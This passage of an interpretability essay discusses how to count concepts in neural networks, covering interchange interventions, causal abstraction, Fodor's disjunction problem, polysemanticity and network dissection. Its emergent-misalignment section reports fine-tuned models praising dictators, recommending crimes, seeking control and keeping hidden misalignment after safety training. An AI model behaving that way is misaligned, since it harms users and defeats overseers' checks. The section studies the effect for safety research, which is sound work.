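The reverse can happen too. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald, 2026) studied sentences that repeat a word in a list of alternatives. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" sounds redundant on its own, but much better if we know that she might study physics in France or Spain, or maths in Germany or France. People seem to notice the difference, since 72.3% of 119 participants given such a context ended the list by repeating the earlier word, compared with 28.2% of 117 given a plain list.

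The researchers then looked for the difference inside language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the model's state at each of the two mentions of "France" and copied it into a later "France", where the sentence could continue with either subject. Across a wide range of models, the state from the physics half made "physics" more likely, and the state from the maths half did the same for "math". The word was the same throughout, so the effect must have come from the context stored in the state.

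By the swap criterion, these are two representations when the model predicts the next words about her studies, though they would presumably be interchangeable for a question about the capital of the country she might visit. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that both mentions keep some of the original meaning of "France". Copying the whole state cannot show whether the model has two concepts of France or one concept with extra information attached. Finding out would require swapping only part of the state.

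### Two circuits with equal outputs

Interchangeability agrees with the consumer criterion of the previous section if the researcher swaps the whole state and checks every consumer. In practice, researchers often check only the final output, as in all the experiments above, and then the two criteria can disagree.

Consider a network that handles a and b in parallel:

p = a

q = b

y = p + q

Input a produces p = 1 and q = 0, input b produces p = 0 and q = 1, and both produce y = 1. Copying p and q from an a-case into a b-case leaves y at 1, so the two cases pass the swap test. But if we delete the connection from p to y, the output for a falls to 0 while the output for b stays at 1. In a network where y's only input is a neuron h = a + b, deleting the connection from h to y would affect both outputs.

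The consumer criterion exposes the parallel circuits if p and q are among the consumers, because p responds only to a and q only to b. Patching would also expose them if the researcher recorded p and q instead of just y. Averaging the two states might not, because the average is p = 0.5 and q = 0.5, which again gives y = 1. It would expose them if each circuit passed its signal on only above a threshold of 0.6, because y would then be 0. The averaging experiment on Llama 2 therefore counts against separate routes that interfere with one another, as Dumas and colleagues intended, but less clearly against separate routes whose signals add up.

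The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the network. The swap test covers only the network as it stands, and an edit or further training may change one circuit but not the other. As with Kim's jade example, testing an edit only on a-cases gives no assurance about b-cases.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

The most serious objection concerns swaps of part of a state. Such a swap needs an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the state so that the part to be exchanged has its own coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is some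 evidence that networks store certain properties in non-linear ways, which a rotation would miss.

The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are. The network must solve the task, and it must be large enough, and ordered in the right way, to have room for the algorithm's variables. No two inputs may produce the same state in any layer, and each layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, these last two conditions let the map do the algorithm's work itself, because it can recover the input from a layer's state and then choose a state that produces whatever output the algorithm gives.

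This is especially awkward for counting concepts. The algorithm still has to give the right outputs, but the theorem puts almost no constraint on its intermediate variables, which are what we want to count. One algorithm might have a variable for "dog head" and another might have separate variables for the two directions. With a powerful enough map, both would score 100% on the same network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. On the task of comparing two equalities, they replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which had seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It could even exceed 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

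They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Eight-layer maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task at around step 3,000. The maps also aligned it with untrained models of every size, including sizes that never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover models that are untrained or haven't yet learned the task, because it assumes a network that solves it.

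One reply is to allow only linear maps. A later layer begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the large model's own performance, as one would hope. They find the restriction appealing but say they can't justify it. The dilemma arises because the restriction will hide anything the network stores non-linearly.

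*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a different reply. It compares the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects implement all sorts of programs. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result without changing the definition. On their view, a network may well implement every such algorithm, but few of those facts explain anything, because a good explanation also has to predict what happens on new inputs. For example, if a child who can compare shapes and faces has a general idea of sameness, she should be able to compare arrows too.

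The evidence partly supports them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But their main results already used test examples the map had not seen, and random networks still passed. To rule out the empty alignments, the new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones, and someone has to decide which differences count.

The dilemma is also limited in scope, because it undermines only the inference from "these states are interchangeable" to "this part of the state is the concept". Copying a whole state requires no alignment map, so the theorem does not affect the results on translation or on the two mentions of France. It also does not affect the comparison of the three small networks, as long as h and g are copied together.

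### Misleading swaps within a subspace

Swaps based on a linear map can also make one concept look like two. In the merged network, both outputs equal h and g is unused. Suppose we copy only the coordinate for a, which is (h + g)/2, from an a-case into a b-case, instead of copying the whole state. The b-case starts with a = 0 and b = 1, and the swap sets a to 1 while leaving b at 1. Now h = 2 and g = 0, so the outputs rise from 1 to 2. This change makes the network appear to distinguish a from b, although it responds to both in exactly the same way.

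In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a closely related effect as an interpretability illusion. It involves one direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Swapping values along a line between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. They argued that the result is unfaithful because it depends on a direction that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that earlier layers may write a property along a line that lies partly along such a direction, so its involvement doesn't by itself show that the result is unfaithful.

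Both sides are partly right about the small network. As Wu and colleagues would say, the input a does write along the line that we swapped. But the outputs changed because the swap added an a to a b that was already there, which shows that a has an effect, not that its effect differs from b's. The swap also combined values that each occur normally into a state that never does, since a and b are never both 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with swaps that produce such unnatural states, some of which are harmless.

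In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that the problem is wider than the original dispute suggested, because it can arise even when neither direction is idle. It is enough for one direction to separate the inputs cleanly and another to steer the output, even if the network never connects them. They prove that some linear map will join the two directions and pass the test if the separation is large enough. To demonstrate this, they invented a grammar rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They then found an alignment for it in the model Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

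Their more worrying example is a variable that researchers had taken seriously, the carried one in addition. People carry a one when they add 27 and 64, so a language model might plausibly have a variable for it. That variable would be disjunctive, since many pairs of digits add up to more than nine. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional part of the state in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to hold this variable, because swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they deleted that part, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional parts left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, as the researchers acknowledge, but this is still strong evidence that the model was not using that part of the state to add.

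When counting concepts, it helps to compare swapping part of the state with swapping all of it. In the invented grammar, the learned swap makes masculine and feminine subjects look like different cases for verb choice. Copying the entire state of "woman" in place of "man" should leave the verb singular, because both nouns are singular and English verbs do not change with gender. If a difference between two cases appears under the partial swap but not the full one, the partial swap probably created it.

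## One concept if one training signal shaped the response to every case

The criteria of use and interchangeability apply to a finished network. A third criterion concerns what made the network respond to each case in the first place. It has its roots in a problem about meaning that Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem in 1984. Suppose that a mental state means whatever causes it, and that both dogs and distant foxes cause a certain state. The state then means "dog or distant fox", so someone who enters it on seeing a distant fox has made no mistake. Every apparent error adds another disjunct to the meaning in this way, so no thought can ever be false.

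Fodor (1987), quoted in Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguishes two kinds of state that A and B are each sufficient to cause. One kind has the content "A or B", while the other has only the content A and is false whenever B causes it. The second kind complicates the count. If the dog-head unit also fires for the occasional fox, foxes need not be a second concept or part of a broader one, because the firing may be an error.

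### Which causes fix the meaning

Roche and Sober asked whether probabilities alone could determine which of its causes a state represents. One rule is that a state means whatever is most probable given the state. This rule selects "dog or distant fox" over "dog", since the wider description covers more of the occasions on which the state occurs. Another rule is that a state means whatever makes the state most probable. If dogs produce it 90% of the time, distant foxes produce it 20% of the time, and the two are equally common, then "dog or distant fox" produces it 55% of the time and the rule correctly selects "dog". But the dog affects the state only through an image on the retina, and that image predicts the state at least as well as the dog does, so the rule can't select the dog over the image. Roche and Sober examined eight such rules and 240 combinations of them, and none could both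 exclude the fox and select the dog over the retinal image.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. Foxes cause the "dog" state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, dogs would carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out three conditions for a state to mean X:

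1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a fact about the order of learning.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivate at a bell only because they first salivated at food, but their salivation does not mean "food".

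Asymmetric dependence is a plausible way to separate errors from genuine disjuncts, but it doesn't help much with counting concepts. In the dog-head unit, neither direction depends on the other, because cutting the left-facing pathway would leave the right-facing one working. The same is presumably true of cats and cars in neuron 4e:55, so the theory gives both units a disjunctive content without determining whether each represents one concept or several. The theory also has trouble with artificial causes. A microelectrode could trigger the "dog" state in a brain whether or not dogs could, and a researcher can set a network's neuron to any value.

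The main alternative appeals to function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. In the same way, a state can have the function of indicating dogs even if it sometimes occurs when no dog is present. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea defend versions of this idea but disagree about which part of the history matters.

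The standard example for teleological theories of content is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. On Millikan's account, the signal's meaning depends on the mechanism that uses it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them something to eat, so the signal means "frog food". On Neander's account, the meaning depends on what the visual system was selected to respond to. That system cannot detect nutritional value, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving". A frog that snaps at a small dark bead rolled past it has made an error on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists further candidates, including "fly". Each theory gives a definite answer, but we cannot use the frog's history to choose between them, because the properties they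 pick out all contributed to the same successful meals.

A neural network has no evolutionary history, but Shea's theory also allows functions that come from learning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, suggest that this makes the theory suitable for artificial systems. Training then takes the place of natural selection, with the advantage that the rule for what counts as success is written down.

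### The error signal in the small network

The small network from the first section, with h = a + b and g = a − b, shows what the function view implies for counting. Suppose we train all three versions from the same starting point, with both outputs equal to h/2 and g unused. Each output is then ½ for every a-case and every b-case. The targets, t₁ and t₂, are the outputs that we want the finished version to give. The squared error is

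E = ½(y₁ − t₁)² + ½(y₂ − t₂)²

and the error signal that reaches h is the rate at which E changes as h changes:

∂E/∂h = ½(y₁ − t₁) + ½(y₂ − t₂).

A negative signal means that a larger h would reduce the error. The two terms are the contributions from the two outputs.

| Version | Targets for a | Targets for b | Signal from a | Signal from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −¼ − ¼ = −½ | −¼ − ¼ = −½ |
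| Partly merged | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −¼ − ¼ = −½ | −¼ + ¼ = 0 |
| Separated | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −¼ + ¼ = 0 | +¼ − ¼ = 0 |

An output sends h the same signal for a and b exactly when it has the same target for both. Adding the signals across outputs can hide a difference between a and b, so the signals have to be compared output by output. In the separated version, the total is zero for both a and b, but only because one output's signal pushes h up and the other's pushes it down by the same amount.

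The same errors determine whether an output comes to depend on g. The weight from g to an output changes in proportion to (y − t) × g, where g is 1 for a and −1 for b. With equal numbers of a-cases and b-cases, the changes cancel if the targets are the same, and the output still doesn't depend on g. If the targets differ, the changes add up and the output begins to distinguish a from b. Training the output weights can therefore turn this one starting point into each of the three versions, depending on the targets.

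By the training criterion, a and b make up one concept for an output if the output had the same target for both. The consumer criterion agrees here, but only because training succeeded. If training stopped too early, an output might still treat a and b alike even though its targets for them differed. The consumer criterion would then count them as one concept, and the training criterion would not. To apply the training criterion, an analyst also needs the training record as well as the finished network, because the error signal is zero for every case in all three versions once the outputs match their targets.

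### Sharing that no target rewarded

The training criterion is most convincing when two features share a neuron by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that this can happen even when there are plenty of neurons, so superposition, the usual explanation for sharing, is not the only one. A network starts with random weights, so each feature happens to match some neuron slightly better than the rest, and training strengthens that match. If two features start out best matched to the same neuron, both may stay there.

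Such collisions are fairly common. With n features and m neurons, any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting on the same neuron, so an average of n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs collide. For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, that is about 32 pairs, even though there are four neurons for every feature. Not every collision lasts, because training can separate features that interfere with each other.

When neurons are scarce, the pattern of sharing is less random. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer as having limited capacity, with each feature taking up some fraction of a dimension. In its toy model, features share neurons only if giving any one of them slightly more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount, so features of similar importance are more likely to share.

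Training did not reward the combination of cats and cars in 4e:55 as such, whether it arose by accident or because the network lacked room. ImageNet never gives a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car the same label, so no output needed "cat or car". Sharing a neuron may have reduced the total error by saving room, but pairing any other features that rarely appear together might have saved as much. A beagle facing left and a beagle facing right always have the same label. This difference in labels is a better reason for treating 4e:55 and the dog-head unit differently than the claim that cats and cars are "unrelated". Shi and colleagues point out that a mixed response alone doesn't show whether accident or lack of room produced it, but the number of concepts would be the same either way.

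However, a strict reading of the criterion would, awkwardly, split the dog-head unit by breed, though not by direction, because beagles and poodles have different labels. The training signals for both breeds lower the outputs for cars, but they push the outputs for beagles and poodles in opposite ways. The unit is therefore more like the partly merged network than the merged one.

### Training on one case and testing another

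Nobody has a usable record of every signal that shaped a large model. We can instead apply the criterion to future training, and treat two cases as part of one concept if further training on one changes the response to the other. Anyone who can train the model can test this.

Suppose we train one output of the small network on a single a-case, adjusting its weights from h and g. Since h and g are both 1, the two weights change by the same amount. For a b-case, h is 1 and g is −1, so the two changes cancel and the response to b does not change. Surprisingly, this is true even of the merged version, which treated a and b identically before this training.

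Now suppose the network encodes the difference between a and b more weakly, with g = s(a − b). A training step that changes the response to a by 1 + s² units changes the response to b by 1 − s². If s is 0.1, the response to b changes 98% as much as the response to a. If s is 1, the response to b doesn't change. How much training on a affects b therefore depends on how strongly the hidden layer encodes the difference between them, even if no output uses that difference yet. The forward-looking test can give two concepts where the consumer criterion gives one, and its results are a matter of degree.

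### Emergent misalignment

Training a large language model on one kind of case can change its responses to unrelated cases. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect Betley's team called emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

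In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect outside code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any one area made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding incorrect answers through reinforcement learning also made the reasoning model o3-mini broadly misaligned. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suspect that training drew on something already in the model.

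They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations before fine-tuning. Of its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation increased most after training on bad answers, and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. Ten had strong effects. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This feature would ordinarily be described as disjunctive, since it becomes more active after training on insecure code, bad medical advice or bad legal advice.

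Training on a narrow task can spread good behaviour too. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model misaligned by training on insecure code returned to 0% misalignment after further training on just 120 examples of secure code.

Nadaf tested more directly whether the shared structure exists before the bad training begins. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. From the differences in activations, he derived a four-dimensional subspace for each of four areas: code, medicine, finance and extreme sports. On average, these subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. When he removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the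 same size left them at 27.5%. When he added the shared subspace to the original model's activations, up to 45.4% of answers were misaligned.

This is strong evidence that the different kinds of bad advice share something inside the model, but weaker evidence that the model represents "misalignment" as a single concept. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model generated answers, eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

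The effects of training also spread unevenly. Nadaf measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable misaligned answers became relative to aligned ones. Training on bad financial advice raised this margin on medical questions by 51 units, but training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by only 11. With such uneven effects, the test "training on one changes the other" does not sort cases into neat groups. Under any cut-off between 11 and 51, finance and medicine would belong together when the training was on finance, but not when it was on medicine.

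Other studies find more divisions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) qualifies the easy repair that OpenAI reported. It describes GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. These models passed the standard tests but still sometimes gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code data. The effect of the good training spread to most questions but not to those, so the forward-looking test would group the cases differently depending on which training one used.

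The result of the security-course control is less settled than the main effect. In Nadaf's fine-tunes, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational models 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the original order. The main effect also appears in much larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

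### One loss for everything

A critic could say that the training criterion is far too broad. Pretraining applies the same loss, the error in predicting the next word, to every sentence in a language model's training data. If a common training signal were enough to unite cases, all of those sentences would fall under one concept.

But one formula can produce very different signals. All three versions of the small network used squared error, and the signals for a and b still differed wherever the targets did. The test is whether the two cases push the same state in the same way for the same outputs.

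That reply works in principle, but in a large model most of a training signal's effect may be common to nearly all text. Nadaf measured how far the first training step would move the model towards misaligned answers. A step on insecure code moved it in that direction, but a step on harmless chat moved it slightly further (the cosine similarities were 0.019 and 0.023, against almost zero for a random direction). Insecure code had a larger effect than identical code in an educational frame, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. The pattern was similar after full training, where bad advice spread over four areas raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 units and the same amount of good advice raised it by 115.2. Without a matched control, almost any two kinds of text would seem to belong to one concept.

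### Signals that never separated the cases

Fodor had a more fundamental objection. Suppose a student learns to enter a certain state when she sees a dog, and her lessons include only dogs. Just after they end, she sees a fox and enters the same state. We could say that she learned "dog" and has made a mistake. We could equally say that she learned "dog or fox" and is right, because a fox on the last day of lessons would have had the same effect. If we reply that the teacher would have corrected her, we are relying on what the teacher meant, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning without assuming any.

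This is less of a problem for people who study neural networks, because they aren't trying to explain where all meaning comes from. If the developers would have labelled a fox "fox", an analyst can call the network's response an error. But that tells us what the developers wanted, which may not be what the network learned. This gap also makes goal misgeneralization possible, where a system learns a different goal that fitted its training equally well.

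Emergent misalignment has this structure. The 6,000 examples are consistent with learning to write insecure code and with learning to act like someone malicious, and nothing in them favours the narrower lesson. Later work suggests why models often learn the broader one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that researchers who compared the two solutions argue that the broad one is more stable, has a lower loss and was more influential in pretraining. If so, the model's existing representations determine which lesson it learns. Pretraining may have helped form those representations, but an analyst could not have predicted the result from the fine-tuning data alone. Harmless data can also have this effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which training on outdated names for birds unexpectedly changed the identity that a model adopted.

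### The same network with another history

Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained and the other's weights were set at random and happen to match. The historical form of the criterion implies that the first network has concepts and the second has none, although they respond identically to every input.

Philosophers know this problem from Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson that comes into existence by coincidence. Swampman talks as Davidson would, but on standard function-based theories he has no thoughts about anything. Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion. They compare it to the discovery that water is H₂O, which implies that a liquid that only looked and tasted like water would not be water, even if people naturally thought it was. David Papineau replies that the theory only describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there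 are no Swampmen. Shea holds that Swampman would start without settled contents but acquire them as he learned from his successes and failures.

The forward-looking form of the criterion avoids the problem, because two identical networks will change in the same way if they receive the same further training. But it no longer takes past training into account, and its result depends on the training method and on which weights are free to change. In the small network, for example, if the weight from g were frozen at zero, everything the output learned about a would apply equally to b.

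The replies of Millikan and Neander seem irrelevant to predicting what a network will do, since the duplicates behave alike whatever we say about their concepts. Training history matters when someone wants to know whether a response is a mistake. Suppose two identical networks have dog-head units that fire for foxes. One network's developers labelled foxes as dogs, while the other's never showed it a fox. The first unit's response is what its training rewarded, while the second's may be a mistake, and no test on the finished networks could reveal the difference.

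## One concept if the cases fall under one human category

Researchers explain networks to other people, so they naturally count concepts in human categories. By this criterion, the dog-head unit represents one concept and the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 represents several, because only the dog-head unit's triggers share a familiar name. Researchers can apply the criterion without a training record or a map of the later layers. A familiar description also helps people predict new cases, since anyone told that the unit detects dog heads will expect it to respond to breeds missing from the examples.

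The criterion depends on what counts as a human category, and a broad definition includes almost anything. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Researchers have discussed the things that activate 4e:55 for years, so on a literal reading those things now fall under a human concept too. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by starting from a fixed list of ordinary labels and measuring how well they fit.

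### Scoring a description by overlap

David Bau and colleagues introduced the standard way to do this, network dissection, in 2017. It uses images in which annotators have marked the pixels that show water, a bullring and so on. For each unit, it finds the pixels where the activation is in the top 0.5% and compares them with the pixels under each label. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

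IoU = (pixels where the unit fires and the label applies) / (pixels where the unit fires or the label applies, or both).

The unit gets whichever label scores highest. Because this allows only one label per unit, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the search to formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. The search starts with single labels, then repeatedly combines the ten best formulas with further labels and keeps the ten best results.

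Suppose a unit fires on ten image patches, of which five show cats, four show cars and one shows a lamp. The whole collection has eight cat patches, five car patches and one lamp patch. The three cat patches the unit doesn't fire on show sleeping cats.

| Formula | Patches covered | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.38 |
| cat OR car | 13 | 9 | 14 | 0.64 |
| (cat OR car) AND NOT asleep | 10 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 |
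| ((cat OR car) AND NOT asleep) OR lamp | 11 | 10 | 11 | 0.91 |

The last step raises the score by adding a label for a single patch, which may match by accident. Allowing longer formulas never lowers the best score on the same images, because a search that allows up to four labels includes every formula with three or fewer. A high score for a long formula is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents everything in it.

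The number of labels also depends on which concepts the annotators listed. One label describes the dog-head unit perfectly if the list includes "dog head", but the best formula needs an OR if the list has only "dog head facing left" and "dog head facing right". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the IoU score into parts to find the best formula with certainty, but the result still depends on the list. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas separately for different ranges of a unit's activation, so one unit can have different descriptions for strong and weak firing, and the number of descriptions depends partly on the number of ranges.

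Mu and Andreas tried their method on the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 with one label per unit and 0.099 with up to ten. Some of the gain was clearly real. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula added baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, which raised the IoU to 0.17.

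Mu and Andreas could not tell from the formulas how many concepts each unit represented, so they inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 31% were polysemantic and that 69% (88 units) had learned a meaningful combination. In 28 of those 88, the labels had no obvious connection. For example, the formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images showed that it was detecting vertical rails, for which the annotators had no label.

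Anyone counting labels would have made a splitting error here. The researchers avoided it by finding a human category outside the list, which suggests that the criterion should be whether people could find a suitable category, not whether they already have a word for it. This criterion is more reasonable, but it makes "polysemantic" a provisional verdict, because some of the 31% might have a unifying description that nobody has thought of.

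Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One neuron fires when the second sentence mentions eating, sitting or sleeping. It probably responds to all three because such verbs often go with a particular answer, though a person could also group them as quiet activities. In this network, the better a short formula described a neuron, the less accurate the predictions tended to be when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). Mu and Andreas suggest that simple word rules describe a neuron well when it relies on a crude shortcut. A good fit to human labels therefore doesn't show that the network has learned what people mean by them.

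### Several descriptions for one feature

Work on language models has mostly replaced fixed labels with free text, but the usual methods still give each feature a single description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that gives each feature five descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the feature's activations, converts them into vectors that reflect their meaning, and sorts those vectors into five clusters. A language model then reads the 20 passages with the highest activations in each cluster and describes what they share.

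Kopf and colleagues scored descriptions with a method adapted from *CoSy* (2024). A language model writes ten texts that fit the description, and the score, called AUROC, is the probability that one of them activates the feature more strongly than a random text does. A useless description scores about 0.5. The figures below are averages over selected features, which are neurons for GPT-2 XL and Llama and sparse autoencoder features for the rest.

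| Model | Best rival method | PRISM, average of five descriptions | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the last column, but it gives PRISM five attempts and each rival method only one. Five scores drawn at random between 0.3 and 0.7 would average 0.5, while the best of the five would average 0.63. The average over all five descriptions is a harsher test, and there PRISM falls behind on three of the four models. That test is arguably unfair to PRISM, since a rare but real second meaning may activate the feature only weakly. On GPT-2 XL, PRISM matches the best rival method even on the average, so the extra descriptions seem to pick up something real, at least for that model.

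Neither column shows how many concepts a feature has, because the researchers fixed the number of clusters at five. When they allowed more clusters, the best description improved but the average got worse, as coherent patterns broke up. To tell one concept from several, PRISM measures how similar the five descriptions are in meaning. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the similarity was 0.38, and a human annotator rated the coherence of the same five groups at 0.40. A feature in Gemma Scope had five descriptions that all concerned time, and both PRISM and the annotator gave it a high score. The agreement is encouraging, though the study had only seven participants and eight features. It supports the claim that PRISM can reproduce human judgments about which topics belong together, but it doesn't show whether the network treats those topics alike. PRISM would presumably give a low score to a neuron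 that responds to "bank" in both senses, even if the neuron was only tracking the spelling.

### Human categories are often disjunctive too

The criterion depends on human categories having more unity than a list joined by "or". Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic reason to doubt this in his *Philosophical Investigations*. Board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall are all games, but he could find no feature common to them all. Some involve winning and losing, some require skill, and some are just amusing. He compared these overlapping similarities to the resemblances within a family, where some members share a nose and others share a way of walking.

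Wittgenstein anticipated the reply that games, or kinds of number, do have something in common, namely "the disjunction of all their common properties". He answered that this is only playing with words, and that we might as well say that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

The reply about the thread applies to a formula like "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which lists the cases without identifying anything they share. But if "game" is one concept without a common feature, then failing to find a visual resemblance between cats and cars isn't enough to show that neuron 4e:55 represents two concepts. The overlapping resemblances among games don't set them apart from cats and cars, because such resemblances can link almost anything. A cat resembles a toy cat, which resembles a toy car, which resembles a car. The way people use the word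 "cat" stops them from following the chain that far, and resemblance alone doesn't explain that usage.

Other human categories depend on a purpose. In 1983, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied ad hoc categories, such as things to take from a burning house, which people put together to serve a goal. Children, pets, photographs and jewellery have little in common except that people would want to save them from a fire. Barsalou found that people still judge some members of these categories to be better examples than others, just as they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. However, ad hoc categories are less well established in memory than categories such as birds.

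A neuron that fired for children, pets and jewellery would probably look polysemantic to a researcher who hadn't realised that these are all things people would save from a fire. It is just as easy to mistake several concepts for one, because a little ingenuity will find a category for any list. For example, cat faces and car fronts are both popular subjects for wall calendars. We can test a proposed category on cases outside the original list. If 4e:55 detected calendar subjects, it should also respond to lighthouses and mountains. Similarly, the unit for vertical rails should respond to prison bars. Kim required the same projectibility of jade, and it seems a better standard than whether a description sounds natural.

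Experiments suggest that people find some disjunctions hard to learn. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin reported that people were slower and less systematic at learning categories defined by "or" than categories defined by "and". In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared ways of dividing eight objects into two groups of four. The objects varied in shape, colour and size, each of which had two values. People easily learned a group such as "black", took longer to learn "black triangles or white squares", and took longest to learn groups that required memorising every object.

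Jacob Feldman proposed in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a category depends on the length of its shortest formula. "Black" needs one term and "(black AND triangle) OR (white AND square)" needs four, while the hardest of the 1961 groups needs ten. This measure helps distinguish the two units in InceptionV1. "(dog head AND left) OR (dog head AND right)" shortens to "dog head" if every head faces left or right, but "cat OR car" can't be shortened.

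The measure still depends on which terms are basic. If "left-facing dog head" and "right-facing dog head" were basic terms, the dog-head formula would not shorten either. Difficulty also depends on practice. In experiments that Lyle Bourne reported in 1970, the differences in difficulty between types of rule largely disappeared after people had solved several problems of the same type. Beginners' difficulty with disjunctions may therefore reflect their habits more than any limit on what can be a single concept.

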